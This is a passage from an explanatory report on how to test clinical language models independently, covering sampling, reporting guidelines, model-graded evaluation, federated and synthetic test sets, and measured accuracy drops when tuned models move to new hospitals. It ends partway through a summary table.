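Counting each labelled note once gives a recall of 196 ÷ 210, or 93%, and a precision of 196 ÷ 235, or 83%. Both are too high because the sample contains too many easy notes with an obvious word in them. To correct this, the team weights each labelled note by the number of notes it represents. The model then catches an estimated 190 × 10 + 6 × 50 = 2,200 of the year's 2,500 falls, a recall of 88%. It wrongly flags 30 × 10 + 9 × 50 = 750 notes, so its precision is 2,200 ÷ 2,950, or 75%.

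The team has labelled 1,400 notes, about half as many as before, but enrichment has saved less work than that suggests. The corrected recall has a margin of about 7.4 points either way, while a plain random sample of 1,400 notes, with about 70 falls, would have given a margin of 7.6. Enrichment saves work only if the search finds nearly every positive note, and this search missed a fifth of the falls. The model also missed four of the sampled falls that the search had missed, and those four represent 200 falls, two-thirds of all the model's estimated misses. One more or one fewer would move the recall by two points.

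Two shortcuts in choosing notes for the test set overstate recall. If the team labels only notes that contain a search word, it will report a recall of 95% but miss falls described in unusual ways. If it takes the positive notes only from those the company's own model flagged, that model's recall will be 100% however many falls it misses.

### Running the test once

Before the test, the company hands over a fixed version of the model, with its prompt and its cut-off. If the cut-off needs adjusting to the hospital's notes, the team uses notes that aren't in the test set. The company doesn't see the labels until the hospital has the results, and the two agree in advance that the hospital will publish the results.

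The same model can give different answers to the same note each time it is run. McKinney and colleagues suggest running each case several times and fixing settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The team can do this and still test only once if it decides beforehand how to use the extra runs. The falls nurse will see only the first answer, so the first run should supply the main result and the others should show how often an answer changes. The team also needs a rule for notes to which the model gives no usable answer. Park and colleagues gave such failures a score of zero, and the falls nurse would experience them as misses.

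McKinney and colleagues advise planning separate results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but a test sized for the overall score is too small to measure each group precisely. If 28 of the 139 falls are in patients over 80, a recall of 90% in that group has a margin of 11 points either way. To measure recall to within five points in a group that makes up a tenth of patients and has falls at the same rate as the rest, the hospital would need 27,800 random notes. Drawing extra patients from the group and reweighting them would be better. Otherwise, the hospital should report the wide margin and not claim that the model works equally well for everyone.

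### What authors should report

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts the TRIPOD checklist for prediction models to studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate a language model in healthcare. The adapted checklist has 19 main items divided into 50 subitems, and 14 of the main items and 32 of the subitems apply to every study. The table lists the items that matter most for an independent test.

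| Step | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Use | The intended use, its place in the patient's care, the users and the target population |
| Notes | The source of the training, tuning and test data, and the dates of the oldest and newest text in each |
| Exclusions | How they handled missing or unbalanced data, and why they left any out |
| Labels | The labelling guidelines with examples, the labellers' number and background, the share of data that more than one person labelled, and their agreement |
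| Model | The name, version and last date of training, the settings and, for closed models, the date of the run |
| Prompt | How they designed and chose it, and which data they used to develop it |
| Cut-off | How they chose it, and why |
| Patients | The number with and without the condition, and how the development and test groups compare |

Two of these rows are the most useful for finding problems with in-house tests. One lists the data the team used to develop the prompt, so a reader can tell whether the same data served as the test set. The other gives the dates, so a reader can tell whether the model could have been trained on the test notes.

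Gallifant and colleagues stress that the checklist is for reporting and doesn't measure quality. A team could complete every item for a poor test. Authors have to give the sample size but not justify it, and no item calls for results by subgroup. Only studies of a model inside a clinical workflow have to state whether the team had a protocol and registered the study. Tests on past records are exempt, although they make it easiest to try several analyses and report one. The panel planned to revisit the guideline every three months, so later versions may close some of these gaps.

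Authors often report much less than this. The review *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 studies of kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM. Most studies described their background and aims adequately, but many gave incomplete information about their data or omitted details of the model and its prompts.

### When another model does the grading

The falls model outputs yes or no, which anybody can compare with a label. If it also wrote a summary of each fall for the nurse, someone would have to judge the summaries, and having clinicians do this is slow and expensive. Many teams now use a second language model instead, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge".

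Williams and colleagues tested how well language models could grade answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The questions were simulated requests for clinical advice, not hospital records. Five language models and local clinicians had answered each question. Six other Rwandan clinicians then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information and potential for demographic bias. Five models scored the same answers using these criteria and four worked examples. These five models date from 2025 and are now well behind the best.

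A model counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 matched them on 4 of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on 3, GPT-5 on 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 was too harsh on 8 criteria, and Gemini was too lenient on 8. A hospital could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same product depending on which model it used.

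Every model failed at grading answers for demographic bias. Almost all gave perfect scores to virtually every answer, although the local clinicians saw bias in some. This is the most worrying result, because a hospital that used such a model to check for bias would find almost none, even if it was there.

The researchers also combined the five models into "juries" that averaged their scores. The best jury matched the clinicians on 5 criteria, but the researchers set its weights by fitting the models' scores to the same clinicians' scores. This is tuning on the test set, so the jury could easily do worse on new answers. A jury that weighted every model equally matched the clinicians on only 1 criterion.

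Agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.53 between models, 0.32 between clinicians, and 0.22 between a model and a clinician. Models can therefore look reliable because they share the same faults. The clinicians had a bias too, favouring answers written by people more strongly than any model favoured answers from its own family. Gemini and Claude strongly preferred longer answers, while the clinicians preferred them only slightly.

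Claude's scoring is appealing because it costs about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician's. Williams and colleagues used a simple prompt without tuning, and they suggest that adding Rwandan guidelines might narrow the gap. They also note that OpenAI's HealthBench study found that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. HealthBench's graders answered yes or no to specific points that clinicians had written for each case, which is much easier than scoring "local context" from 1 to 5.

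A team building a clinical test set should write specific yes-or-no criteria and have clinicians grade a random sample of the outputs themselves. It should then report the model's agreement with the clinicians separately for each criterion, because a good average could hide a complete failure on one.

### Public sets and submission services

The hospital in the example doesn't share its notes with anyone outside. This protects the patients and the test, but other researchers can't check the result and other companies can't use the set. Hospitals that want to share a test set can do so in four main ways.

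| Arrangement | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved researchers download de-identified notes | Most of the patients' privacy, and everyone's ability to check results | Secrecy, since developers can read the notes and train on them |
| Researchers submit models and receive scores | The notes and the secrecy of the test | Outsiders' ability to study errors, and usually variety, if one hospital runs it |
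| A coordinator sends the model to many hospitals, which return scores | The notes, and the variety of patients and writing styles | Central checks on labels and errors |
| Anyone downloads synthetic records | Patients' privacy, and certainty about the right answers | The gaps, mistakes and odd wording of real notes |

MIMIC and the n2c2 competition sets, including the social-history notes from Boston and Washington, belong in the first row. These datasets have let researchers compare hundreds of methods on the same notes, and no other arrangement lets outsiders read the errors one by one.

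Public datasets of clinical records such as MIMIC may not be independent tests, because developers can also train on them. According to Jiang and colleagues, the vast majority of clinical language models got their medical training text from a small set of public sources, chiefly MIMIC and PubMed, the index of biomedical papers. A test on MIMIC is therefore not independent for most of these models, even if the test patients' records were left out of later fine-tuning.

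ReMedE draws on 668,331 notes from NYU Langone Health, a group of hospitals in New York. Its five tasks are to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, denial of an insurance claim, and a score for the burden of chronic illness. Each task has between 87,974 and 421,429 patients. Jiang and colleagues said in November 2025 that they planned to let trusted researchers submit models to ReMedE and receive standard results without access to the notes.

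The Lang1 team split the data by date. For most tasks, the training data ran from 2013 to May 2021, with later test sets from June to December 2021 and from 2024. The 2024 notes matter most because Lang1 was pretrained on the hospitals' notes up to 2023, so it can't have been trained on them. The pretraining collection included the 2021 test notes, so Lang1 had probably been trained on their text, though not their labels. A few patients appear in both training and test data, and the team reports that this did not raise the readmission scores.

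The 2024 notes are a temporal test for Lang1, which was trained on records from the same hospitals, and an external test for other institutions' models. A ranking that mixes the two kinds of test would favour Lang1, and New York University would be ranking its own model against competitors. The service would be more useful to a hospital choosing a model in New York than to one in Ohio.

Developers can still tune on the scores when the test notes are hidden. If a developer submits 20 versions and keeps the best, that version's score is too high, just as it would be after picking the best of 20 prompts on an in-house set. A service can guard against this by limiting submissions or by keeping a second set of notes for one final run.

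### Sending the model to the hospitals

In federated evaluation, developers send their model to each hospital, and the notes stay there. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an open platform for this. Each hospital prepares its data with the same software and registers the dataset on a central server without uploading the records. The developer packages the model with everything it needs to run. The hospital runs the package on its own machines and sends back only the scores.

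Federated evaluation is safer for patients than federated training because hospitals send back a few scores, which carry far less information than changes to the model's weights. The model can run without a network connection, so the hospital can check exactly what data leaves its systems.

MedPerf's largest early use was a competition on brain tumour scans, in which 41 models ran at 32 sites on six continents. MLCommons, the industry and academic consortium that created the platform, reported that 51 institutions were in a follow-up study by August 2024. Early users complained of thin documentation and minimal error logs, and the organisers had to check by hand that each model suited each dataset. These early uses were all in imaging or surgery, and Karargyris and colleagues mention language processing only as something MedPerf could support.

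Drawing a test set from many sites is worth the extra work because a model's accuracy can vary between them. One model tested on scans was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*.

Clinical notes would be harder to handle than scans. Each hospital would have to label its own notes, so it would need the codebook as well as the model, and nobody could compare notes from two hospitals to check that the labellers understood the codebook in the same way. Each hospital's sample would also be small. If ten hospitals split the falls test and labelled 278 notes each, every hospital would have about 14 falls. The combined recall would be accurate to within five points, but each hospital's own figure would have a margin of about 16 points, too wide to distinguish merely good recall at a site from poor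 recall.

The developer takes a risk too, since hospitals receive a working copy of the model. Companies such as OpenAI don't share the weights of their best models. MedPerf can call such models over the internet, but then the clinical notes go to the company or its cloud provider.

Newer hardware may solve this. Since August 2026, MedPerf has also run on Google Cloud machines that keep the data and the model encrypted in memory. According to Mitchell, neither the hospitals nor Google can see the patient data or the model's code. Before any data reach the machine, the hospital gets cryptographic proof that the machine is running the approved program. Google DeepMind (2026) uses the same cloud service for what it calls double-blind evaluations, in which the developer never sees the evaluator's questions and the evaluator never gets the model's weights. This would suit a test of a closed model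 on hospital notes very well. However, the encrypted records have to travel to Google's machines, whereas MLCommons describes MedPerf's principle as keeping medical data on the provider's premises, and some hospitals will not accept the change.

### Synthetic records

Artificial records put no patient at risk if their authors build them without patient data, and anyone can download them. Park and colleagues add that a real chart contains only what somebody wrote down. If a model lists a diagnosis that is missing from the chart's problem list, the evaluator can't always tell whether the model or the chart is wrong. In an artificial record, the author knows the right answer.

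Synthetic Hospital has 1,268 patients with 5,602 visits. The team started from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and extracted the diagnoses and findings from each. They grouped questions that could plausibly describe the same person at different times. One patient, for instance, has a burst appendix, a diabetic crisis eight months later and respiratory failure eight months after that. The language model Kimi 2.5 wrote the profiles and timelines around these fixed facts. The team released 200 patients for public testing and 800 for training. They kept the answers for the other 268 private and use an automatic scorer for that set.

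Ten physicians each reviewed ten charts, five real and five artificial, and said which were which. They were right 53% of the time (95% confidence interval 43% to 63%), about what guessing would give. This is weaker evidence of realism than it sounds, because the team had first converted the real charts, which came from MIMIC-IV, to the artificial charts' format, expanded their abbreviated laboratory results and removed sections that only one kind of chart had. The conversion was reasonable, since the layout would otherwise have given the answer away, but much of what makes real notes hard for a model is their layout, abbreviations and disorder. Five real charts is also a very small sample.

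Park and colleagues acknowledge that their records don't simulate missing information, contradictions or documentation errors. The records are also based on exam questions, whose writers include the details that matter and leave out most of those that don't, so the charts keep some of the tidiness that makes exam cases easier than real patients. The questions are public, so a general-purpose model may have been trained on them. Keeping the answers for 268 patients secret doesn't help much if the model has memorized the questions those patients were based on.

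The benchmark was still difficult for the models. The best of ten, Kimi 2.5 with extended reasoning, reached an F1 of 0.73 when listing a patient's diagnoses. Seven physicians averaged 0.66 on 13 of the patients, and the best reached 0.89. The team built the patients from facts that Kimi had extracted, which may have given the model a small advantage.

Lopes and Félix (2026), in *LusoClin*, made 54,518 artificial notes in European Portuguese, a language with almost no public clinical text. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, mostly on real Brazilian notes. Medical professionals and students then judged whether notes were real or artificial. The reviewers took 67% of the real notes for artificial ones, but this was only four of the six real notes on which both reviewers agreed. Agreement between reviewers was no better than chance, with a kappa of −0.04.

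Counting every vote on the 71 notes that had two reviewers is fairer. Reviewers said "artificial" in 75% of their votes on artificial notes and 57% of their votes on real ones. They could tell the two apart a little, but often suspected real notes too, perhaps because most of the notes they were shown (57 of these 71) were artificial. The real notes were also Brazilian, and one reviewer in Portugal gave Brazilian wording as a reason for doubting one. After the review, the team replaced Brazilian expressions, corrected accents and discarded over 40% of the notes, so the reviewers never saw the final version.

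Artificial notes make a good test set only if models that do well on them also do well on real notes. Checking this requires some real notes, and studies in which people guess whether a note is real don't check it. Gan and colleagues took a better approach. They trained models on about 15,000 artificial epilepsy letters written by GPT-5 and tested them on the 300 real letters, whose labels two senior epilepsy specialists had checked. The artificial letters could be shared with other researchers, while the real ones stayed inside King's College Hospital in London.

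Even this test was not independent of the site. GPT-5 had worked from ten templates that the team made by removing identifying details from real King's letters, so the models had indirectly learned that hospital's way of writing. Letters from another hospital would have been a harder test.

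## Measured drops for models trained or tuned on clinical records

In most published comparisons of in-house and outside scores, researchers fine-tuned a model on labelled notes, then tested it on more notes from the same source and on notes from another source. Many of these models are versions of BERT, an early language model that classifies text but doesn't write any. All are much smaller or older than the best models of late 2026, so the results are evidence about tuning a model and moving it to a new source, not about what current models can do. Below, a point means 0.01 of AUC, F1 score or accuracy.

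### Later patients at the same hospitals

The smallest change from an in-house test is to use later notes from the same hospitals. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, studied ClinicLLM, a BERT model trained on 7.2 million notes from one New York health system. With 109 million parameters, it was small even for 2024. They fine-tuned it on admission notes from four hospitals to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. They randomly split notes from December 2012 to June 2021 into a tuning set and a first test set. A second test set contained notes about new patients from July to December 2021.

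The AUC was 0.769 on the random split and 0.736 on the later patients. This 3.3-point drop is an average over four hospitals of very different sizes, so the drop may have been larger at some of them. The paper identifies the hospitals only by number.

| Hospital | Notes used for tuning | Later patients, one model for all four hospitals | Later patients, model tuned on that hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
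| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 |

At Hospital 4 the shared model did barely better than guessing. On the random split it had scored 0.709 there, almost the same as Hospital 3's 0.712, so the in-house test showed no sign of the problem. The paper doesn't state how many of the later notes came from each hospital. If Hospital 4 supplied the same share of them as of the tuning notes, it had about 440, with some 63 readmissions, and the margin of error on its AUC is roughly eight points either way. Chance could explain part of the 20-point fall but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

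The researchers found no sign that Hospital 4's notes had changed in late 2021. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better. At all four hospitals, the median was between 2.1 and 2.4 on the random split and about 3.0 on the later notes. Hospital 4's later notes were no harder to predict than Hospital 1's, but the model could no longer predict which of Hospital 4's patients would come back. A hospital that checked only whether its notes still resembled the training notes would have missed the failure.

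The number of tuning notes doesn't fully explain the differences between hospitals either. Hospital 3 had only about a thousand more tuning notes than Hospital 4, but performance was far better at Hospital 3. When the researchers tuned on equal numbers of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2, performance was still better at Hospital 1.

Tuning a separate model for each hospital helped most where the shared model was worst. The abstract gives relative gains of 0.25% to 11.74%. In AUC points (0.01 each), the local models gained 0.2 at Hospital 2, 1.7 at Hospital 3 and 6.0 at Hospital 4, and lost about 0.7 at Hospital 1. Hospital 4's own model was still little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.572, perhaps because 3,451 notes, with about 500 readmissions among them, are too few to train on.

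Local tuning improved calibration more. The shared model's probabilities at Hospital 4 were off by an average of 42 percentage points, a very large error when only 14% of patients return. Local tuning cut the error to 22 points there and from 27 to 8 points at Hospital 3, but made no difference at Hospital 2.

Another remedy looked good only on the random split. For each of the two small hospitals, Rahman and colleagues tuned the model on over 100,000 notes from the whole system that resembled the local ones. On the random split this raised the AUC from 0.712 to 0.751 at Hospital 3 and from 0.709 to 0.748 at Hospital 4. On later patients it lowered the AUC to 0.679 at Hospital 3 and to 0.500, no better than chance, at Hospital 4.

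### Older and sicker patients

The researchers also broke down the later patients' results by age, insurance and burden of chronic disease, as scored by the Charlson Comorbidity Index.

| Patients | AUC | Share readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 0.752 | 4.5% |
| 18 to 35 | 0.808 | 8.5% |
| 35 to 60 | 0.747 | 11.3% |
| Over 60 | 0.648 | 20.0% |
| Private insurance | 0.764 | 11.2% |
| Paying for themselves | 0.778 | 6.3% |
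| Government insurance | 0.652 | 20.3% |
| Other insurance | 0.640 | 16.8% |
| Least chronic illness | 0.748 | 9.4% |
| Moderate | 0.669 | 20.3% |
| High | 0.614 | 27.1% |
| Severe | 0.581 | 33.0% |

The weaker results for patients who have government insurance, are older or have more chronic illness may largely reflect one pattern. Government insurance includes Medicare, which covers Americans from the age of 65, and older patients have more chronic illness. A shortage of examples can't be the reason, because about half of the tuning notes came from patients over 60.

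Some of the decline would happen to any model, because patients who resemble one another are harder to rank. The low scores within groups therefore don't prove that the model treats older patients unfairly, but a hospital with mostly elderly patients can expect a score nearer 0.65 than 0.74. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Lang1, their later New York model, which predicted readmission worst for patients aged 85 to 90.

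Rahman and colleagues overrate the model's performance on the most ill patients. They conclude that it is comparatively good at finding true readmissions among the sick because its PR AUC rose from 0.24 for the least ill patients to 0.43 for the most ill. But random guessing gives a PR AUC equal to the share of patients readmitted, which was 9% among the least ill and 33% among the most ill. The model's PR AUC was therefore 2.6 times that of guessing for the least ill and only 1.3 times for the most ill.

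The paper lists Black patients among those for whom the model generalised poorly, which is probably too harsh. The AUC was 0.717 for Black patients and 0.727 for white patients, and by the same rough method as for Hospital 4, chance alone could easily produce a gap that small. The lowest and highest scores by race were 0.578 for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients and 0.813 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, groups with only about 700 and 1,100 tuning notes.

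### From American notes to Pakistani notes

Moving a model to another country can change the patients, diseases, note style and labellers all at once. In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four medical models from before 2023 (GatorTron, BioMegatron, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT) on labelled US notes, then tested them on notes from Shaukat Khanum Memorial Cancer Hospital and Research Centre, which has sites across Pakistan. Six clinicians had labelled 200 of the hospital's notes, one per patient, and settled each label by majority vote.

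In the first task, a model marks every mention of a medical problem, test or treatment. The researchers also tuned each model on the Pakistani notes, which shows how much of the drop local tuning recovered.

| Model | Tuned and tested on US notes (F1) | Tuned on US notes, tested in Pakistan | Tuned and tested in Pakistan | Points recovered | Points not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.838 | 0.580 | 0.782 | 20 | 6 |
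| BioMegatron | 0.866 | 0.711 | 0.833 | 12 | 3 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.814 | 13 | 6 |
| BioBERT | 0.867 | 0.697 | 0.832 | 13 | 3 |

Local tuning recovered between 70% and 79% of the drop for every model, so most of the drop came from failed transfer rather than harder notes. (The abstract gives the gain from local tuning as 7.5% to 15%, which leaves out GatorTron's 20 points.) The recovered share is probably a little too high, because the locally tuned models were scored in-house, on notes written by the same doctors and labelled by the same people as the tuning notes.

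Hasheminasab and colleagues attribute the drop to bias in models trained mostly on data from rich countries. Their reverse test complicates that explanation. When they tuned the models on Pakistani notes and tested them on US notes, every model's score fell further than it had in the other direction, with GatorTron's dropping from 0.782 to 0.423. Models tuned in either country did badly in the other, which suggests that much of what they had learned was specific to one set of notes and one team of labellers. However, the Pakistani tuning set had only 120 notes, and models tuned on so few would probably do badly on notes from any other source.

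The local test set was also small, at either 60 or 40 notes. One table lists 120 notes for training, 20 for tuning and 60 for testing, but the text describes a random split of 80% for training and 20% for testing, which would leave 40 for testing. Scores from 40 notes would be less certain, but not enough to put a 26-point drop in doubt.

A second task used nine labels for medication details, such as drug, dose and frequency. GatorTron's F1 fell from 0.959 on US notes to 0.782 on Pakistani notes, and local tuning raised it to 0.858, which recovered less than half of the loss. The US-tuned GatorTron and ClinicalBERT have identical precision, recall, F1 and accuracy on Pakistani notes to four decimal places, with identical confidence intervals, which two different models would not produce. On the US notes, ClinicalBERT's accuracy is given as 0.9934, which is outside its own confidence interval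 (0.9859 to 0.9875) and the same as GatorTron's accuracy. Someone probably copied figures from GatorTron's column into ClinicalBERT's, so ClinicalBERT's reported drop on this task is unreliable.

The drops were largest for questions about a patient's notes. The researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

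| Model | Tuned and tested on US notes (ROUGE-L) | Tuned on US notes, tested in Pakistan | Tuned and tested in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.953 | 0.559 | 0.897 |
| BioMegatron | 0.953 | 0.604 | 0.877 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.934 | 0.291 | 0.791 |
| BioBERT | 0.950 | 0.382 | 0.841 |

ROUGE-L penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer, so part of this drop may come from phrasing. Tuning on local answers teaches a model the local phrasing, which would also explain why it restored so much of the score.

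GPT-3.5, the general-purpose model behind the early ChatGPT and now many generations old, was the exception. The researchers used it without tuning, and it scored higher on the Pakistani notes than on the US notes. Its F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.910 with three labels and from 0.750 to 0.885 with nine, and its ROUGE-L for answering questions rose from 0.626 to 0.742. Hasheminasab and colleagues suggest that its broad training, or its training on human feedback, helped it handle unfamiliar notes, though they call this speculation. A simpler reason is that nobody had tuned GPT-3.5 to the US labels, so it had not learned US labelling conventions that it would then apply to the Pakistani notes. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, since it would favour the US notes, which many researchers have used, over the private Pakistani ones.

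These scores need caution because the researchers seem to have calculated GPT-3.5's differently. Its recall equals its accuracy in every test of marking terms, and its F1 of 0.910 is lower than both its precision (0.921) and its recall (0.912), which is impossible for a harmonic mean of the two. Both patterns arise when someone scores each label separately and then averages the results, giving common labels more weight. The other models' scores show neither pattern. Such an average may also include the label for words that belong to no medical term, which is the most common label and usually the easiest. GPT-3.5's 0.910 is therefore not comparable with BioMegatron's 0.833, and some of its improvement from US to Pakistani notes may come from a different mix of labels. The rise of nearly 12 points in question answering, which had its own scoring, is better evidence that GPT-3.5 performed well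 on the Pakistani notes.

### A drop that local tuning did not recover

The Lang1 results show that a raw drop in performance can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues did not pretrain Lang1 on MIMIC, so the Boston notes in MIMIC-III were an external test. They tuned the one-billion-parameter version on New York notes for three tasks and tested each tuned model on patients from both cities. They also tuned a version on the Boston notes. The table gives the AUCs.

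| Task | New York patients in 2024, tuned in New York | Boston patients, tuned in New York | Boston patients, tuned in Boston | Boston patients, no tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.77 | 0.664 | 0.677 | 0.516 |
| Death in hospital | 0.96 | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.443 |
| Length of stay | 0.77 | 0.652 | 0.648 | 0.501 |

The New York models scored 11 or 12 points lower in Boston than in New York (first two columns), mostly because the Boston test was harder. Models tuned in Boston did hardly better there. For readmission, the harder test accounts for about nine of the 11 points and failed transfer for little more than one. For length of stay, the New York model did slightly better in Boston than the local one.

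It was probably harder to predict which of the Boston patients would die, because MIMIC-III covers intensive care, where everyone is seriously ill, while the New York data cover the hospitals' inpatients in general. Only 1.8% of the New York patients in the 2024 test died in hospital, compared with 10.6% in Boston.

The loss from transfer may be larger than one or two points, because the local models were tuned on much less data. The New York readmission data had 362,259 labelled notes for tuning, and the Boston data had about 42,000. For death and length of stay, Boston had about 4,500. The Boston tests for those two tasks had fewer than 600 notes each, so their AUCs have margins of error of two to three points, as wide as the differences between the versions.

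How a hospital should respond to a low AUC, such as 0.66 in Boston, depends on the cause. GatorTron's users in Pakistan could recover most of the loss by labelling 120 notes. Lang1's users in Boston would gain very little from labelling 42,000 notes, and would do better to look for other information about the patients or a different model.

### Outside tests that changed more than the hospital

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model*, report one of the larger drops between two hospitals in the same city. Their BERT model assigns codes from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, an international list of injuries graded by severity, to trauma patients at Daping Hospital in Chongqing, China. They trained it on 10,827 records up to the end of 2022 and tested it on 2,389 records from January 2023 to June 2024. Accuracy fell from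 0.897 on this test set to 0.713 on 244 records from Chongqing Emergency Center, and the F1 score fell from 0.843 to 0.680.

The share of wrong codes rose from 10% to 29%, so the researchers are generous in calling this a slight decrease and a sign of strong generalisation. With so few outside records, the true drop in accuracy could be about 13 to 24 points, and even a 13-point drop would matter to anyone relying on the codes.

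Time is unlikely to explain the drop, because the in-house test already used later patients and the outside records fall within the same period. The types of injury differed, with traffic crashes causing 44% of the Emergency Center's cases and 17% of those in the in-house test. The wording of diagnoses may also matter. When the researchers removed the diagnosis text from the in-house records, accuracy fell to 0.603, so the model relies heavily on phrases that may differ between hospitals. They also note that institutions can code the same injury differently. They didn't tune a version on the Emergency Center's records, and 244 records would hardly have been enough, so how much each difference contributed to the drop is unknown.

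Both scores come from unusually tidy data. Tang and colleagues started with 26,810 patients and kept 13,216 records, excluding, among others, incomplete records and those with rare codes. They filtered the Emergency Center's records the same way. In daily use, the model would also be given the kinds of records they excluded.

The drop for the heart scan model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, is smaller, and much of it may not be due to the model. Its average F1 for detecting conditions was 0.85 on 397 in-house reports from the Cleveland Clinic and 0.78 on 428 reports from the same health system's Florida campus. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* averages F1 over 31 conditions in-house and the 29 that occurred in Florida, giving each condition equal weight however rare it was.

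| Condition | In-house F1 | Florida F1 | Florida reports labelled as having it | Agreement among the in-house labellers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarring of the left ventricle | 0.72 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Thickened papillary muscles | 0.77 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Heart attack | 0.50 | 0.17 | 8 | 0.48 |

The 26 conditions other than these three average about 0.88 in-house and 0.87 in Florida, so eleven positive labels account for nearly all of the drop.

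The score for scarring also looks more like a disagreement over labels than misreading by the model. Only two reports have the label, so an F1 of 0.06 means the model must have flagged at least about 30 others. Four people had labelled every in-house test report and settled differences by vote, and they had often disagreed about scarring. A fifth person labelled all the Florida reports alone and may have used a narrower definition than the one the model had learned.

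Davis, Sounack and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *MedSlice* by having the same nurse practitioner label the outside notes using the same codebook. Their fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model finds where the recent history and the assessment and plan begin and end in a cancer patient's progress note. They tuned it on 487 notes from a breast cancer group. On notes from the gastrointestinal and neurological cancer groups at the same institution, its F1 scores were 0.89 for the history and 0.94 for the assessment and plan. On 50 notes from breast cancer patients at the University of California, San Francisco, the scores fell to 0.82 and 0.87.

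Scores on both sections fell seven points, and a change of labeller can't be the reason. The in-house test was also stricter than a random split because it used other departments' notes. A random split of the breast cancer notes might well have scored above the in-house average of 0.92 and made the drop look bigger. But 50 notes is a small sample, and the researchers tested only their best model in San Francisco. In-house, that model had beaten GPT-4o, an untuned model from 2024, by 11 points on the history and 15 on the plan. Its lead might have been smaller in San Francisco because it was tuned on one institution's notes.

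### Equal in-house scores, unequal outside scores

In-house scores can also fail to show which of two models will perform better on outside data. In *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance*, Funnell, Petousis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models to read the cause of death written by a coroner or medical examiner and mark which groups of drugs had contributed. The texts come from death records rather than hospital notes and have a median length of seven words. The researchers trained the models on 2020 records from ten US jurisdictions and held out about 7,000 of those records for the in-house test. The outside test used 3,335 records from October 2023 to April 2024.

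| Model | In-house F1 | F1 on the 2023–24 records |
|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalBERT | 0.998 | 0.966 |
| BERT | 0.996 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.994 | 0.959 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.984 | 0.968 |

BERT and BioClinicalBERT were 0.2 points apart in-house, but BERT scored 24 points below BioClinicalBERT on the later records. A coroner's office choosing between them by their in-house scores would have had no good reason to avoid BERT. Qwen had the lowest in-house score and the highest score on the later records, though its lead over BioClinicalBERT there was too small to be meaningful.

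BioClinicalBERT is BERT with extra training on the Boston intensive care notes, and Funnell and colleagues credit that medical training for its better result. It may have helped, but the general-purpose models Qwen and Llama did about as well after the same kind of tuning. Training on a much larger and more varied body of text also seems to protect a model from performance drops.

The test on the outside set is also closer to temporal validation than to a test at new sites. Cook County in Illinois and Los Angeles County supplied 77% of the 2020 records, and both reappear in the later outside set. So do several Connecticut counties that had also supplied training records. The only listed places from outside the training areas are Middlesex in New Jersey and Windham in New Hampshire, and these may be errors, since Connecticut has counties with both names.

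BioClinicalBERT misclassified 116 of the later records, and 84 of those mistakes were in the group for other, rarer drugs. In 72 of the 84, it missed a drug that was there, in some cases because the name was unfamiliar. Street drugs change quickly, and a model tuned on deaths from 2020 has had little chance to learn names that appeared afterwards. A surveillance office would also look for new drugs in this group.

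### Reports of stable scores

Some models appear to perform about as well at other institutions. In *Integrating large language models for enhanced predictive analytics in healthcare*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on the records of 42,160 patients in one large health system to predict death within 90 days, admission to intensive care, readmission and suitable treatment. They report an average AUC of 0.84, with only modest differences at three outside institutions.

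The design may explain part of this. Besides imaging reports, the model reads laboratory results, diagnosis codes and demographic details, which vary less in form between hospitals than doctors' free text. Each patient's record also starts from the same kind of event, such as a CT scan of the arteries in the lungs, so the institutions selected their patients similarly. The result is therefore better evidence for moving this kind of model between hospitals than for moving models that read free-text notes.

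Stable scores don't rule out an error that all the institutions share. If the inputs included diagnosis codes entered after discharge, as in the MIMIC-IV study of deaths in hospital, the scores would be too high everywhere. The AUC for readmission was 0.85, well above Lang1's 0.77 on patients from its own hospitals. This may be because patients who needed one of a few scans are easier to predict, or because the codes revealed information about the outcome. Repeating the outside tests without the codes would help to show which explanation is right.

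### Why the drops cannot be averaged

The table lists the main results. The last column gives the score of a version tuned on the new site's own records, if researchers made one.

| Study and task | What changed | Measure | In-house | New data | Locally tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
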